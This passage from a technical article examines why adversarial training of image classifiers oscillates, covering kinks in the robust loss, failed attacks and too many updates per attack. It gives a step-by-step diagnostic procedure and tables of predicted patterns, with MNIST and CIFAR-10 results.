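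Liu and colleagues propose raising the radius gradually from zero to its target, which also makes the kinks grow gradually. On CIFAR-10, a linear increase lowered the error under the adaptive attack from 57.3% to 55.7% for one network. For another, the error fell from 58.2% to 57.7%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs. On MNIST, training also worked with a wider range of learning rates. These gains don't show that kinks were the obstacle, because a small initial radius also helps the weights leave their starting region.

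### Too many updates per attack

A training loop can oscillate for a simpler reason if it updates the weights many times between attacks. The extreme case is the best-response procedure of Balcan and colleagues, which fully refits a linear classifier to each set of adversarial examples. Their 2023 analysis uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, plus a penalty on the squared weights.

Suppose a feature has mean $0.01$ in the positive class and $-0.01$ in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by $0.02$. If its weight is positive, the attack moves the positive class's mean to $-0.01$, and refitting makes the weight negative or zero. If its weight is negative, the attack moves the positive class's mean to $0.03$, and refitting makes the weight positive or zero. With enough such features and a large enough weight penalty, the classifier never converges.

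In a simulation with about 2,000 of these features and one reliable feature that was right 70% of the time, the classifier labelled every unaltered test point correctly but got every one wrong under the worst perturbation. Substituting the formula for that perturbation into the loss and minimising the result gave 70% accuracy both with and without the perturbation.

On MNIST digits 0 and 1, Balcan and colleagues made five updates per attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 20%, compared with 80% for the method that uses the formula. With a single update per attack, the two methods performed about equally, as expected, because they then compute the same gradient away from zero weights. A second update lowered robust accuracy by ten points, and a third brought the total drop to almost twenty.

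### A procedure for telling causes apart

These experiments measured gradients, curvature and accuracy, which several causes can affect in the same way. A more direct test compares the loss before and after individual steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of training examples, turn off random augmentation, and freeze any batch-normalisation statistics. Save the weights before and after one step.
2. Attack both sets of weights. Evaluate the old and the new adversarial examples at the old and the new weights, which gives four losses.
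3. Repeat the step from the same saved weights with half the step size, then a quarter, and so on.
4. Strengthen the attack with random restarts, a reflected loss and at least one method of a different kind. For each example, keep the worst input that any attack has found.
5. Measure saved weights from the whole run with the strengthened attack, and compare the best iterate with the last.
6. Repeat short stretches of training at smaller radii, including zero.

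The change in loss on the old adversarial examples, plus the change from switching to the new ones, gives the total change that Wang, Zhang and Arora split in two. The other two losses show whether the new examples were already worse before the step. For the two-unit network, the four losses separate a kink from a failed attack:

| Step | Input | Loss at old weights | Loss at new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
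| First step, perfect attack | old, $+1$ | 1.425 | 1.408 |
| | new, $-1$ | 1.425 | 1.437 |
| Ninth step, attack started at 0.5 | old, $+1$ | 1.301 | 1.288 |
| | new, $-1$ | 1.518 | 1.529 |

In both steps, the loss on the old input falls and the recorded loss rises. Before the first step, the two inputs had equal loss, so the switch happened at a kink in the robust loss. Before the ninth, the new input's loss was already higher by 0.217, so the earlier attack had failed to find it. If the new input has a lower loss than the old one at the new weights, the latest attack has failed, since it could have returned the old input.

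Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Step too long for the curvature | The loss rises on the old adversarial examples, and a short enough step makes it fall | Derived from the descent lemma |
| Kink | The loss falls on the old examples but the switch adds more; at a tie, the rise shrinks in proportion to the step size | Derived, and calculated for the two-unit network; only indirect evidence in image networks |
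| Attack misses the worst input | A stronger attack raises the loss at unchanged weights, and a smaller step size does not close the gap | Derived; observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Attack stuck where the loss is flat | The weight gradient is almost zero, but another attack finds a high loss | Derived from a one-weight example |
| Many updates per attack | Weights on weak features keep changing sign, and one update per attack removes the problem | Sign changes proved for linear classifiers; benefit of one update observed on MNIST |
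| Random batches | The rises disappear when each step uses all the examples | Derived for small enough steps away from kinks |

Repeating one step from the same weights is more informative than halving the step size during a run, because zigzags and batch noise both shrink with the step size. With momentum, the update may not follow the current gradient, so the loss on the old examples can rise even when the curvature is harmless. Taking one plain gradient step from the saved weights removes this ambiguity.

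Comparing the iterates mainly tests the attack, although zigzagging across a kink can also leave the last iterate slightly worse than the best one. If the strengthened attack ranks the saved weights differently from the training attack, the recorded minimum was low partly because the training attack failed.

Changing the radius separates the attacker's effects from ordinary ones, but it does not separate the kinks caused by ties from the attack error. Both disappear at radius zero, so any remaining rise in the loss must come from the step size, the batches or corners in the activation. A smaller nonzero radius reduces the gradient jumps and usually makes the attacker's search easier too, so an improvement there is no evidence for kinks until a stronger attack at the original radius has left the recorded loss unchanged.
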